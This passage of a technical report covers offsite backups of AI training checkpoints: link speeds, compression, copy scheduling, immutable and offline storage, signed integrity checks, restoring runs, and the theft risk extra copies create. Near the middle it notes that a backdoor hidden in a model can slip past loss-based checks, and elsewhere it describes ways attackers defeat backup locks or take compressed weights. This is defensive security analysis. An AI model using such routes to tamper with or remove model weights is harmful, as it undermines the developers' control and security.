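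They argue that the machines at each end usually limit a transfer more than the network does. Storage may be too slow to read the data at the source or, more often, to write it at the destination. Encryption and integrity checks also use processor time. They recommend a buffer of fast flash storage at both ends. Fang's company, Zettar, sells software and equipment for this, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but independent transfers also support the claim.

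A US laboratory in Livermore, California, had to copy 7.3 petabytes (PB) of climate data to laboratories in Illinois and Tennessee. Lacinski, Liming and colleagues (2024), in *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation*, report that the 100 Gb/s links could have delivered both copies in two weeks. The job took 77 days, mainly because the Livermore file system could supply only about 1.5 GB per second (12 Gb/s).

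The team sent the data from Livermore only once, then copied it between the other two laboratories at up to 7.5 GB per second. Sending it from Livermore twice would have taken even longer. A developer with two vaults could relay checkpoints the same way, but the first vault would then have to be able to send data out, which would also help a thief.

Better-prepared sites can transfer data at close to the link's full speed. In 2025, engineers at ITER, the international fusion project, sent simulated experimental data from Marseille to San Diego, about 10,000 km away, over a dedicated 100 Gb/s path. The transfer averaged 78.2 Gb/s, according to ESnet (2026), the US research network that carried part of the traffic. Fang and colleagues report similar speeds in two transfers of their own, one with full encryption and integrity checks. Globus' *Argonne researchers move 1 PB of data from Chicago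 to Dallas* describes a faster demonstration that moved the petabyte in less than six hours, at an average of about 370 Gb/s or more.

| Transfer | Data moved | Average rate | A 16.6 TB checkpoint at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago to Dallas (Globus) | 1 PB | at least 370 Gb/s | 6 minutes |
| Switzerland to California (Fang and colleagues) | Test files | about 84 Gb/s | 26 minutes |
| Marseille to San Diego (ESnet) | 176 TB | 78.2 Gb/s | 28 minutes |
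| 5,000-mile loop in the US (Fang and colleagues) | 1 PB | 76.6 Gb/s | 29 minutes |
| Out of Livermore (Lacinski and colleagues) | 7.3 PB (8.2 PB in decimal units) | about 10 Gb/s | 3.7 hours |

Most of these were research networks with experts tuning both ends, so an ordinary commercial link may do worse. A developer should plan on perhaps three quarters of line rate at best and measure its own route before relying on that figure.

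For checkpoints, the source is unlikely to be the bottleneck, because a training cluster's storage is far faster than any link in the table, but the vault's storage might be. A single large hard disk can hold the whole 16.6 TB, but writing that much at a typical 250 MB per second takes more than 18 hours. A vault that takes daily copies should therefore spread each one over several disks or receive it on flash storage first.

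### Sending less data

A developer with a slow link can shrink the copy in several ways. The easiest is to leave out the 16-bit working weights, as Tao and colleagues' software does. This cuts the largest benchmark checkpoint from 16.6 to 14.2 TB without losing any information.

Sending only the working weights would cut it to 2.4 TB, at the price of a rough restart. That may suit a last-resort copy.

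Storing a checkpoint as its difference from the previous one can shrink the data without losing any information. Successive checkpoints contain almost the same numbers, so comparing them bit by bit and writing a 0 wherever they agree produces long stretches of zeros, which compress well. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) applied this to a public series of checkpoints stored as 16-bit weights. The compressed difference was as small as 38 per cent of its uncompressed size, and the method worked better late in training, when the weights were changing less.

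Comparing bits can make a small change in a weight look large. In the bfloat16 format, 1 and the next number below it, about 0.996, differ in eight of their sixteen bits. *ULPack* (2026) avoids this by numbering all the possible values in order and subtracting the positions, so these two neighbours differ by 1. It also uses the size of each weight to predict how far that weight will have moved. Its files were up to 27 per cent smaller than those of ZipNN, a compressor for model weights, and up to 11.5 per cent smaller than those of FM-Delta, another method based on differences.

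Compressing the 16-bit weights helps little with a full checkpoint, though, because the developer need not send them. Most of the data is in the 32-bit numbers of the optimizer state, and results for 16-bit weights do not show how well those would compress. The methods are more useful for a weights-only copy. Compressed to 38 per cent of their size, the 2.4 TB of working weights would take up about 0.9 TB, which a 1 Gb/s link could carry in two hours.

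*BitSnap* (2025) compresses the optimizer state by approximating its values. It sorts them into clusters and replaces each value with the nearest of a small set of 8-bit values, which halves the size of the optimizer state. For the weights, it saves a complete base checkpoint and then only the values that have changed, plus one bit per weight to mark which ones changed. It reports that this makes the weights 16 times smaller. The marker bits alone take up a sixteenth of the size of the original 16-bit weights, so almost no weights can have changed between those checkpoints. Many more would change over a full day of training, so the saving on an offsite copy would be smaller.

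If the largest MLPerf checkpoint compressed as well as the test models did, halving its optimizer state and leaving out the working weights would shrink it to about 7.1 TB. A run restarted from the smaller checkpoint would not match the original exactly, so a developer should test such a restart on its own model before depending on one.

Differences also complicate recovery. A difference can't be used without the checkpoint it refers to, so if each one refers to the one before, a single damaged file makes every later one unusable. If each difference refers to the last full copy instead, recovery needs only two files, but the differences grow as training moves away from that copy, so the developer has to send a new full copy from time to time. The software must also compress the data before encrypting it, because well-encrypted data looks random and doesn't compress.

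A 10 Gb/s link can transfer even the largest full checkpoint in about four hours, so these methods are hardly worth the trouble for a daily copy. The approximate ones make sense mainly when the link is slow, for example because its speed is capped to prevent theft.

### What a fresher copy is worth

If a training run costs $1 billion and lasts 100 days, each day costs $10 million. A developer that loses the site halfway through the run and has no offsite copy loses $500 million of work. With daily copies, the newest one is 12 hours old on average, so the loss is about $5 million. With hourly copies, the loss is about $200,000.

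A site loss is unlikely in any one run. If a site suffers one every 50 years on average, the chance during these 100 days is about 1 in 180. Multiplying by that chance gives the expected loss, which is what a schedule of copies can reduce:

| Offsite copies | Average progress lost | Loss if the site is lost | Expected loss over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 days | $500 million | $2.7 million |
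| Weekly | 3.5 days | $35 million | $190,000 |
| Daily | 12 hours | $5 million | $27,000 |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | $0.2 million | $1,100 |

Weekly copies remove 93 per cent of the expected loss, and daily copies remove 99 per cent. Going from daily to hourly copies saves only another $26,000 over the whole run, which might not pay for the faster link. If site losses happened once a year, the figures in the last column would be about 50 times larger, and hourly copies would save about $1.3 million more than daily copies. These estimates cover only the cost of repeating the training. They exclude the destroyed hardware and the delay while the developer finds a new cluster, neither of which depends on how often checkpoints are copied.

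They also leave out the time each copy spends in transit. For daily copies of the largest checkpoint over a 10 Gb/s link that delivers 8 Gb/s, the transfer takes 4.6 hours, which raises the average loss from $5 million to about $6.9 million. For hourly copies at the speed of the Marseille transfer, it takes 28 minutes, which almost doubles the average loss. Once copies are frequent enough, a faster link reduces the loss more than copying more often does.

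### Young's formula

In 1974 the computer scientist John W. Young derived a simple rule for how often a long computation should save its state. Suppose each save stalls the work for a time $s$, the interval between saves is $T$, and failures come once every $M$ on average. The stalls then waste a fraction $s/T$ of the running time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which wastes a further $T/(2M)$. Frequent saves raise the first cost and lower the second, and the total is smallest when

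$$T = \sqrt{2sM}$$

For routine failures, the formula gives reasonable intervals. MLCommons' 16,000-accelerator cluster fails about every three hours and can tolerate a 28-second stall per checkpoint, so the formula gives a best interval of about 13 minutes. MLCommons' rule of thumb, 20 checkpoints per expected failure, gives 9.3 minutes.

The rule of thumb gives too few copies for site loss. If a site is lost once in 50 years, 20 copies per loss means one copy every two and a half years, so a 100-day run would finish without any. The interval from Young's formula grows only with the square root of $M$, the mean time between losses. If each copy stalls training for 30 seconds, the formula gives an interval of about 3.6 days for one loss in 50 years and about 12 hours for one loss a year.

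Copying more often than that costs little extra. In the $1 billion run, a 30-second stall costs about $3,500. Counting both stalls and expected loss, copying every 3.6 days would cost about $195,000 over the run, and copying daily would cost about $375,000. The difference is 0.02 per cent of the budget, so a developer unsure of its local risk can reasonably choose daily copies.

Thirty seconds is also a pessimistic figure, because an offsite copy made from shared storage need not stall training at all. With $s$ at zero, the best interval under the formula is also zero, which means copying continuously. Other costs then set the limit, and a developer can convert them into seconds of stall. If each copy costs $100 in bandwidth, storage and staff time, that equals 0.9 seconds of idle accelerators, and the best interval for one loss in 50 years is about 14 hours.

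The formula assumes that stalls and intervals are short compared with $M$, that every copy is usable at once and survives the disaster, and that failures happen at random at a constant rate. The last assumption is the weakest for site loss. After the first drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf, the danger to neighbouring ones was clearly much higher than a week earlier. If a developer there expected to lose its site within a month or so, and each copy stalled training for 30 seconds, the formula would give a copy every three and a half hours. A sensible schedule therefore speeds up as the threat rises, and the developer needs a link with enough spare capacity to do this at short notice.

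Young's formula also leaves out theft. If each transfer gives a thief another opportunity, the best interval between copies is longer than the formula gives. But some of the risk comes from having a second site at all, and copying less often does not reduce that part.

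## What protects a backup from deletion and corruption, and how is a run restored from it?

If the vault mirrors the training site automatically, deleting a checkpoint at the site also deletes it at the vault, however far away the vault is. If a checkpoint was already damaged when the software saved it, the offsite copy has the same damage, and copying more often only transfers the damage sooner.

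Code Spaces, a company that stored program code for software developers, went out of business this way. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces its last notice to customers. On 17 June 2014 an intruder got into the control panel for the company's machines and storage at Amazon and demanded a large fee. When the company changed its passwords, the intruder used spare logins created in advance and started deleting. Within 12 hours most of the company's data was gone, along with its backups, including those it called "offsite backups". Some customers could still export their code.

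The company's early checks suggested that the intruder lacked the private keys needed to log into the machines, but deleting the machines from the control panel didn't require those keys. Similarly, encrypting a checkpoint stops a thief from reading the file but doesn't stop an intruder from deleting it.

Software faults can also delete several copies at once. In February 2011 a bug in a storage update removed the mail of about 0.02 per cent of Gmail users, although Google kept copies in several data centres. Google recovered the mail from tapes, which the bug could not affect because they were offline.

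### How often attackers go after backups

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand money for the key. A victim with good backups can refuse to pay, so attackers have a reason to destroy the backups first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It describes a "systemic shift" towards attacks on backup systems, including the deletion of backups in cloud storage.

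*Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers in Mandiant's cases "often" disabled or deleted backups, but it gives no percentage. In about 10 per cent of intrusions, the attackers tried to extract passwords from a widely used backup product made by Veeam.

Surveys by companies that sell backup products give higher figures. Veeam (2025) surveyed 1,300 organisations, 900 of which had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Computer Weekly (2025) reports that 89 per cent of attacks in the survey targeted backup storage, and that attackers changed or deleted a third of the storage they targeted. Object First's *Summary of the Veeam Ransomware Trends Report 2025* gives 89 per cent as the share of organisations, not attacks. Either way, the figure includes failed attempts. A developer should expect ransomware attackers to target its backups,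 and should not assume that they will fail.

Survey evidence is mixed on whether recovering from ransomware is getting easier. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 66 per cent of victims whose data had been encrypted used backups to recover, up from 54 per cent a year earlier. But Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware* (2026) describes a survey in which 39 per cent of victims recovered at least three quarters of their data, down from 57 per cent. Both findings could be true, because a victim may use its backups and still recover only part of its data. Neither survey was about AI developers, whose attackers may want the model more than a ransom.

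Backups do not prevent theft, and ransomware attackers increasingly steal data as well as encrypting it. Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected theft in 77 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, up from 57 per cent in 2024. They suggest that attackers consider theft a more reliable way to get paid now that more victims can restore their data. In Sophos' survey, attackers both encrypted and stole data in only 16 per cent of attacks. That survey includes many attacks that victims stopped early, while Mandiant counted intrusions that ended in ransomware and included suspected thefts.

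### Immutable storage

Immutable storage prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting data before a set date. AWS's S3 Object Lock is a typical example. The backup software uploads each file with a retention date. The service keeps every upload as a separate version, so a new file with the same name does not replace the old one. Until a version's retention date passes, the service rejects any command to delete or alter it. An ordinary delete command succeeds but only hides the file behind a marker, which the owner can remove.

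An authorised user can always move the retention date later. Whether anyone can cancel the protection early depends on the type of lock:

| Type of lock | When it ends | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | On the retention date | Users with a special permission |
| Compliance mode | On the retention date | Nobody, including the account's owner |
| Legal hold | When a user removes it | Users with permission to manage holds |

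Governance mode prevents accidents, but an intruder who takes over a sufficiently powerful account can bypass it. Compliance mode prevents that too, but it also makes mistakes permanent. If an engineer locks a 16.6 TB checkpoint for ten years instead of ten days, the developer must pay to store it for all ten years, which comes to about $46,000 at a typical cloud price of $23 per terabyte a month.

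Suppliers use the word "immutable" for both kinds of protection, so the research firm Omdia, which conducted the survey that Compare the Cloud describes, defined the term "absolute immutability". According to SecurityBrief Asia, it means that nobody can modify or delete the backup, not even an attacker with the organisation's administrator passwords. Only 16 per cent of the organisations surveyed had such backups. StorageReview's *Omdia Study Highlights Declining Ransomware Recovery Rates and the Immutability Gap* adds that many systems sold as immutable still let administrators delete the data. Object First, which published the survey, sells immutable storage, but a buyer can check whether a system allows this by trying to delete a locked file from the most powerful account.

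The training site's account needs permission to add checkpoints to the vault, even if the vault has separate accounts, but it should not be able to delete checkpoints or change the lock settings. Kutscher recommends separating backup systems from the company's central user directory, because an intruder who controls the directory could otherwise become a backup administrator.

Even a lock that no administrator can remove can be bypassed. Storage equipment checks the retention date against a clock, so anyone who can set that clock past the date can make the lock expire. Some products therefore keep a separate clock that administrators cannot freely change. In AWS's compliance mode, the only way to delete a locked file early is to close the entire account. AWS keeps a closed account's contents for 90 days, which gives the developer time to notice and reopen it.

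An attacker who controls the hardware can defeat a software lock. In one case that Sadayappan and colleagues describe, attackers used the remote-management system of a nine-machine backup cluster to overwrite its operating system, and the victim lost access to its backups. A developer that runs its own vault must protect remote-management access as carefully as the data. Retention locks also don't protect backups from physical destruction, such as by fire or missiles.

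An intruder can also wait for the locks to expire. Suppose the vault locks each checkpoint for 14 days and then deletes it automatically. If the intruder stops new copies from arriving and makes the monitoring system keep reporting success, the vault will be empty two weeks later. The vault should raise its own alarm when a copy is late and never delete its last verified checkpoint because of age alone.

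### Offline vaults and tape

An offline vault connects to a network only during supervised transfers. Between transfers, a remote intruder cannot send it commands, so the vault's safety does not depend on the storage software working correctly.

In a typical transfer, two employees connect a receiving machine to the network at a scheduled time. The machine copies the checkpoint and verifies that it is complete, and the employees then disconnect the machine. They write the data to tape or disk, remove the medium and lock it away. An auditor can find a missing item using a log of serial numbers, seals and the people who handled each item. Requiring two people makes it harder for one insider to destroy or remove a copy.

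A data diode can replace the temporary two-way connection. It has a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so data can travel only towards the vault. Because the receiver cannot send a request for lost packets, the sender adds redundant data or repeats the transmission. A diode prevents anyone from copying the checkpoint out over the same link, but it can still carry malicious files in. To restore a run, staff have to carry the storage media out of the vault or open another connection.

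Tape suits offline storage because a cartridge does nothing until someone puts it in a drive. The LTO-9 format, which several manufacturers share, holds 18 TB per cartridge before compression, and a full-size drive writes up to 400 MB per second. The largest MLPerf checkpoint at its published size of 18 TB would therefore exactly fill one cartridge:

$$\frac{18 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{400 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 45{,}000\ \text{seconds} = 12.5\ \text{hours}$$

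Writing a checkpoint of the calculated size, 16.6 TB, to tape takes 11.5 hours. Reading it back to check it takes another 11.5 hours, so one drive can only just write and check a copy each day. Four drives could each write a quarter of the checkpoint in about three hours, but the developer would then have to keep track of four cartridges, and losing any one would make the copy unusable.

The newer LTO-10 format holds 30 or 40 TB per cartridge, which leaves room for a second checkpoint, but it is no faster. LTO-10 drives cannot read LTO-9 cartridges, so a vault should keep a working drive of the right generation away from the training site. A fire that destroyed the only compatible drive would delay the restore.

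### What an integrity check can reveal

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 256 bits. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If the training site computes a file's fingerprint when it saves the file and the vault computes it again later, a match shows that the file has not changed.

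An intruder who can alter both the file and its stored hash can defeat this check. A digital signature prevents that. The training site signs the hashes with a secret key, and the vault checks the signatures with a public key that cannot create new ones. The secret key has to stay out of the intruder's reach, preferably in separate hardware.

Checking each file in a checkpoint separately is not enough, because an intruder or a software fault could combine genuine files from different training steps. The training site should therefore sign a single list containing the step number, the date, and every file's name, size and hash. The date also lets the vault detect an old checkpoint presented as a new one.

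None of this shows that the checkpoint was good when the software saved it, because damaged data can also have a valid signature. A faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run to this cause, not counting any errors that did not stop the job. An intruder who alters the training software can also corrupt the model before the site signs it.

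The developer can look for such damage by loading the checkpoint, measuring the model's error on a fixed set of text and comparing the result with the value recorded during training. It can also run a few more training steps and see whether the error behaves as before. These tests catch damage that affects the model generally, but they can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, because the model's average error may barely change.

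### How many old checkpoints to keep

A developer needs older checkpoints, called generations, as well as the newest one, because some damage goes unnoticed for weeks. Developers also use older checkpoints when training becomes unstable. Maurya and colleagues describe returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the run as the most practical response to a sudden jump in the model's error. When this happened while Google was training PaLM, engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. A recent local checkpoint is enough for problems that appear this quickly.

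Intrusions can take much longer to discover. Kutscher reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days. In cases of espionage and of North Korean workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. Some spies' malware stayed in place for nearly 400 days. An intruder may spend much of that time without touching a checkpoint, so these figures do not measure how long tampering lasts. But if a developer keeps only two weeks of copies, all of them could be suspect.

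Keeping every daily copy for 150 days would take 2,500 TB for the largest MLPerf model. To cover the same period with fewer copies, a developer could lock each daily copy for a week, one copy from each week for five weeks, and one copy from every four weeks for 150 days. The vault would then hold about 15 checkpoints at a time, or 250 TB.

The wider spacing can mean repeating more training after a restore. Suppose an intruder starts tampering on day 60 of a 100-day run and the developer finds out on day 100. If the newest clean copy is from day 56, the developer must repeat 44 days of training, compared with 41 if it had kept the copy from day 59. In the worst case, copies spaced four weeks apart add almost four weeks of repeated work.

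A thief can also steal each old generation for as long as the developer keeps it. Immutable storage does not prevent reading, and checking a hash does not detect copying. In the same example, a copy from day 84 contains most of what the finished model learned and stays locked until day 234, more than four months after training ends. If the developer stops trusting the vault during those months, it cannot delete the copy in compliance mode, but it can make an encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the decryption key.

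Older checkpoints stored in the same vault and encrypted with the same key add little to what a thief can take in one break-in, because the newest checkpoint is the most valuable. They mainly lengthen the time the vault needs protection. On tape, they also add cartridges that someone could lose or steal separately, so 15 need more careful custody than one.

### Official guidance

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is the closest official advice. It recommends immutable backup storage, depending on the system's needs, and signatures and checksums for model files. It also advises keeping an encrypted copy of each model release in a tamper-proof place, with the hashes or keys in a separate secure store. If an update fails or an attacker compromises the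 system, the operator should be able to return quickly to the last known good version.

That guidance, which NSA (2024) announced as support for defence contractors and the owners of US national security systems, is for organisations that run models built by others. It therefore covers finished releases and does not cover how often to copy a checkpoint during training or how to resume from one. It also recommends irretrievably deleting some models and keys once a process that exposes them has finished. An operator cannot delete a file under an unexpired compliance lock, so it must decide which files need permanent protection and which need prompt deletion before it sets any lock expiry dates.

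The US standards agency NIST offers more general advice in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (SP 800-209), from October 2020. It treats isolating backups and ensuring that an organisation can restore them as separate subjects from making the copies. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners published *AI Data Security*, which recommends hashes and signatures for the data used to train and run AI systems.

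None of these documents sets a standard for training checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank review of widely used security standards, concludes that they do not adequately cover the integrity of checkpoints or who may access them. Until a specific standard exists, it advises developers to protect checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and to prepare a response plan for tampered checkpoints.

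### Restoring the run on another cluster

After losing a site, the developer first has to choose which checkpoint to restore. The newest complete copy will do after a fire, but after an intrusion that copy may be corrupted too. Investigators may need days to work out when the tampering began, and restoring the newest copy before then could bring the corruption back.

The developer then fetches the checkpoint and verifies its signature. Moving 16.6 TB takes about five hours over a 10 Gb/s link running at three quarters of its nominal speed, or 11.5 hours from a single tape. The developer also needs the decryption keys, the matching program code and the training data, which must all have survived somewhere else.

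The replacement cluster will probably have a different number of accelerators, which complicates loading because large runs divide the model in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices between accelerators, and pipeline parallelism places different layers on different groups of accelerators. Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different text, and the software often divides the optimizer state among those copies to save memory.

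The saved files usually follow these divisions. In one of Maurya and colleagues' examples, a 13-billion-parameter model split each layer four ways and divided the layers into four groups. Its checkpoint had 204 files, including 16 for the optimizer state. If the new cluster splits each layer only two ways, each accelerator needs the contents of two old pieces, joined in the right order. The software must rearrange Adam's two averages the same way as the weights.

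*Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) solves this by converting the checkpoint into an intermediate form. For each array in the model, it gathers the scattered pieces and saves the full-precision weights and both Adam averages as complete arrays. A cluster with any supported layout can then read the parts it needs. In tests on models of up to 176 billion parameters, training resumed under a new layout and the error continued on its previous curve. The conversion requires another pass over the checkpoint and space for a second copy.

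ByteDance's *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the separate conversion. It stores each piece with a record of which part of the full array the piece contains. When the layout changes, each accelerator uses those records to find and read only the data it needs. ByteDance has used the system for training jobs on thousands of GPUs. PyTorch, a widely used library for training AI models, has a similar feature, as does the software by Tao and colleagues. Changing the layout therefore seems to be a solved problem in principle, but the code for a new model can still contain arrays or settings that the loader doesn't handle correctly.

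The developer must also preserve the training recipe. If the new cluster has a quarter as many accelerators, each can process four times as much text before each weight update, so every update still uses the same amount of data and the learning-rate schedule remains valid. The software must also convert the saved data position, because a record of where each of 16,000 machines stopped reading is of little direct use to a cluster of 4,000. The restored run will not match the original bit for bit, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

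Memory sets a lower limit on the size of the replacement cluster. With 80 GB of memory each, 208 accelerators could barely hold a 16.6 TB checkpoint, with no room for the gradients or the calculations. A few hundred more would allow training to continue, but far too slowly to be useful. If 50 days of work remained on a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, that work would take about 200 days on 4,000 similar ones, even with no loss of efficiency.

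A developer without a second training cluster could rent one or reassign accelerators that serve its existing models. Neither is certain to work at short notice. Other customers may already have taken the capacity available to rent, especially after an attack that damages several data centres, and accelerators used to serve customers may lack the fast connections needed for training. A contract that reserves capacity for emergencies would make a quick restart more likely.

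### Why an untested restore should not count as a copy

In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, another company that hosts program code, accidentally deleted data from its main database. The company found that none of its five backup and replication methods was working properly. One had been failing because of mismatched software versions, and the emails warning of the failure had not arrived. GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had made six hours earlier for another purpose.

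More copies do not solve this kind of problem, because the same fault can affect all of them. If there is a one-in-five chance that the recovery software omits something essential, such as the data position or a configuration file, ten copies made by that software still leave a one-in-five chance that none of them can resume the run. Each copy might still contain the weights, so a thief could use it even if the developer could not resume training from it.

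Many organisations plan for recovery without planning to check their backups. In Veeam's survey, 98 per cent had a written plan for ransomware, but only 44 per cent included backup verification and frequency in it.

A checkpoint restore can be tested with far fewer accelerators than the training run uses. For the largest MLPerf model, 400 accelerators with 80 GB each would have about twice as much memory as the checkpoint occupies. Using them for two hours takes 800 accelerator-hours, or 0.2 per cent of one day's work on a 16,000-accelerator cluster. In that time the developer could load the checkpoint in a new layout, measure the model's error and run some training steps. It could then compare the results with the original run's records.

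People testing a restore should use only what would survive the loss of the training site. If they fetch a missing file from that site or ask its staff for a password, the test has failed. They also have to decrypt the model, so the test machines need the same protection against theft as the training cluster. Using part of that cluster avoids exposing the model at a third site, provided the test machines cannot access the cluster's other files.

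A small restore test shows that the copy contains everything needed to continue training, but not whether thousands of accelerators will be available or whether the network between them will perform well. The developer should repeat the test whenever the checkpoint format, encryption or model code changes.

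## How does an extra copy make theft easier?

A developer can restore a run from a vault because staff there can reach the checkpoint, a link or courier can carry it, and someone can decrypt it. A thief can try to exploit each of these. One more copy adds:

| Addition | What can go wrong | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| A building | An outsider gets into the storage room | Guards, at least two locked doors, regular inspections |
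| Administrators | One of them copies the data, or an intruder takes over an account | Few people with access, two of whom must approve each transfer |
| A network link or courier | Data goes to the wrong destination, or a tape disappears on the way | Fixed destinations, tracked shipments, encryption before departure |
| Stored media | Someone walks out with a tape, or the developer discards a disk without erasing it | A checked inventory and supervised destruction |
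| A route to the keys | A thief gains control of a person or system able to decrypt the copy | Different people in charge of keys and storage |
| A retention period | The copy still exists after everyone has stopped watching it | An end date, when the developer destroys the copy or its key |

A vault is easier to rob than the training cluster in one respect. The cluster spreads a checkpoint over many storage servers, but a vault may keep it on a single tape weighing less than 300 grams.

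### RAND's advice on copies

Much of the thinking about this risk goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. They compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways someone could get closer to stealing a model's weights, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. They found real cases of the great majority, though mostly against targets other than AI developers.

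One of the 38 is the existence of additional, less secure copies. Some are deliberate, such as backups that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't protected well enough. Others are accidental, such as checkpoints left over from training or a researcher's temporary copy that nobody deleted. A thief who finds any of them can bypass the defences around the main copy, however strong they are.

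RAND also introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which many discussions of AI security now use. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop and the measures this probably requires. The measures for storing weights become much stricter from one level to the next:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main requirements for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, mostly guarded cloud data centres, a log of who accessed the weights |
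| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Servers only, no laptops; stronger encryption, with keys in a dedicated management system; controls or regular searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations; machines used for nothing less secure |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate systems, with hardware limits on outgoing data |
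| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights |

RAND says that centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access is critical for SL2. Many other protections depend on this, because a developer cannot monitor or encrypt a copy it has lost track of. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical.

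SL3 allows copies of the weights on a "limited number" of systems, including separate copies for training, research and production, and a vault could be another approved location. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each new copy, and no more than 20 people could have the ability to make one. SL3 forbids any outside service from accessing the weights, so a rented vault could probably comply only if the storage company never received the decryption key.

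Offsite copying becomes harder at the higher levels. SL4 prohibits cloud storage unless the developer's hardware has at least its own room, so an ordinary account with a service such as Amazon's S3 doesn't qualify. At SL5, the weights can leave the isolated network only inside one of the tamper-proof devices, so sending a weekly tape to a vault would break the rule. RAND knew of no working example of such a device in 2024. The SL5 Standard, a later and separate project, covers SL5 in more detail.

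RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because large unauthorised transfers are easier to notice. Regular offsite copies weaken this advantage by making large transfers routine. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, since models still work fairly well at that precision. For the largest MLPerf model, that is about 0.59 TB, or a twenty-eighth of the full checkpoint. A 10 Gb/s link could carry it in eight minutes, compared with almost four hours for the full checkpoint. Monitoring therefore has to check where data goes as well as how much leaves. Producing the smaller version requires access to the decrypted weights, so this risk is greater at the training site than at a vault that doesn't hold the decryption keys.

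Extra administrators are a risk even if every machine is secure. RAND's experts judged that bribing or persuading an employee would more likely than not help a capable criminal group get closer to the weights at an average technology company. The employee doesn't have to know who is paying, because a recruiter can pose as someone else and invent a harmless purpose.

RAND's advice covers only theft. The researchers deliberately left out protecting a model's availability. They therefore did not weigh the benefit of centralising copies against the chance of losing a training run, which matters if a developer follows the advice by keeping everything in one building. Their measures include backup tools, but these are for dealing with compromised devices and accounts.

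A later RAND report applies the levels to algorithmic insights (the knowledge of how to build better models) and identifies 44 attack vectors. Another examines how the US government and leading developers can strengthen the industry's security.

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, gives more general advice on securing AI systems. It recommends regularly backing up weights in secure locations and lists this as a protection against model theft. A backup cannot stop anyone from copying the model, so this advice is consistent with the 2024 warning only if the backup is as well protected as the original. The guide also calls for a central inventory of models in production. A developer would need to add unfinished checkpoints to that inventory, or it might omit the vault's contents.

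### How LastPass lost its backups

The theft from LastPass in 2022 shows how a thief can reach an encrypted backup through the people who look after it. LastPass makes a password manager, which stores a customer's passwords in an encrypted "vault". At the time, the company ran its live service mainly from its own data centres and kept backups in Amazon's cloud storage.

A hacker first broke into part of LastPass's systems and took information. DIGIT reports that LastPass believed its encryption keys were still safe because it kept them elsewhere, in the password vaults of four senior employees.

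The hacker then targeted one of the four employees, according to *Password manager provider fined* (2025) by the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator. The hacker got into the employee's personal device through a known flaw in streaming software and recorded the master password as the employee typed it. A file that marked the device as trusted let the hacker get around the second login check. The same master password opened the employee's personal and business vaults, and the business vault contained the access key for Amazon's storage and the decryption key. With the information from the first break-in, these keys were enough to copy the backup database.

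The main failure was how LastPass stored its keys. It kept the decryption key away from the backup, as security advice normally recommends, but put it beside the key to the storage, so one employee's compromised device was enough to expose both. Another failure was leaving the software flaw unpatched, as RAND notes that a fix had been available for more than two years. A checkpoint vault would have the same weakness if one engineer could both download the files and decrypt them.

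The stolen data included personal information about roughly 1.6 million UK customers, and the regulator fined LastPass £1,228,283. The customers' stored passwords remained encrypted after the theft, according to ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), because LastPass did not hold the customers' master passwords. An AI developer cannot protect a checkpoint in quite the same way, because it must be able to decrypt the checkpoint to resume training and so must keep the key somewhere within its control.

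### Lost tapes and forgotten copies

Backup tapes have gone missing without any hacking. In February 2008 a contractor took ten boxes of backup tapes to storage for the Bank of New York Mellon, and only nine arrived. The tapes held unencrypted personal data on more than 12 million people. In September 2011 a thief in San Antonio, Texas, took backup tapes holding the health records of about 4.9 million military patients from the car of an employee of SAIC, an American defence contractor. SAIC had not encrypted all the data to the federal standard.

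In both cases, the tapes were lost during transport, and their encryption was missing or inadequate. With proper encryption, only replaceable tapes would have been lost, provided the keys were not in the same box or car. The unusual format gives little protection, because anyone can buy a suitable tape drive for a few thousand dollars.

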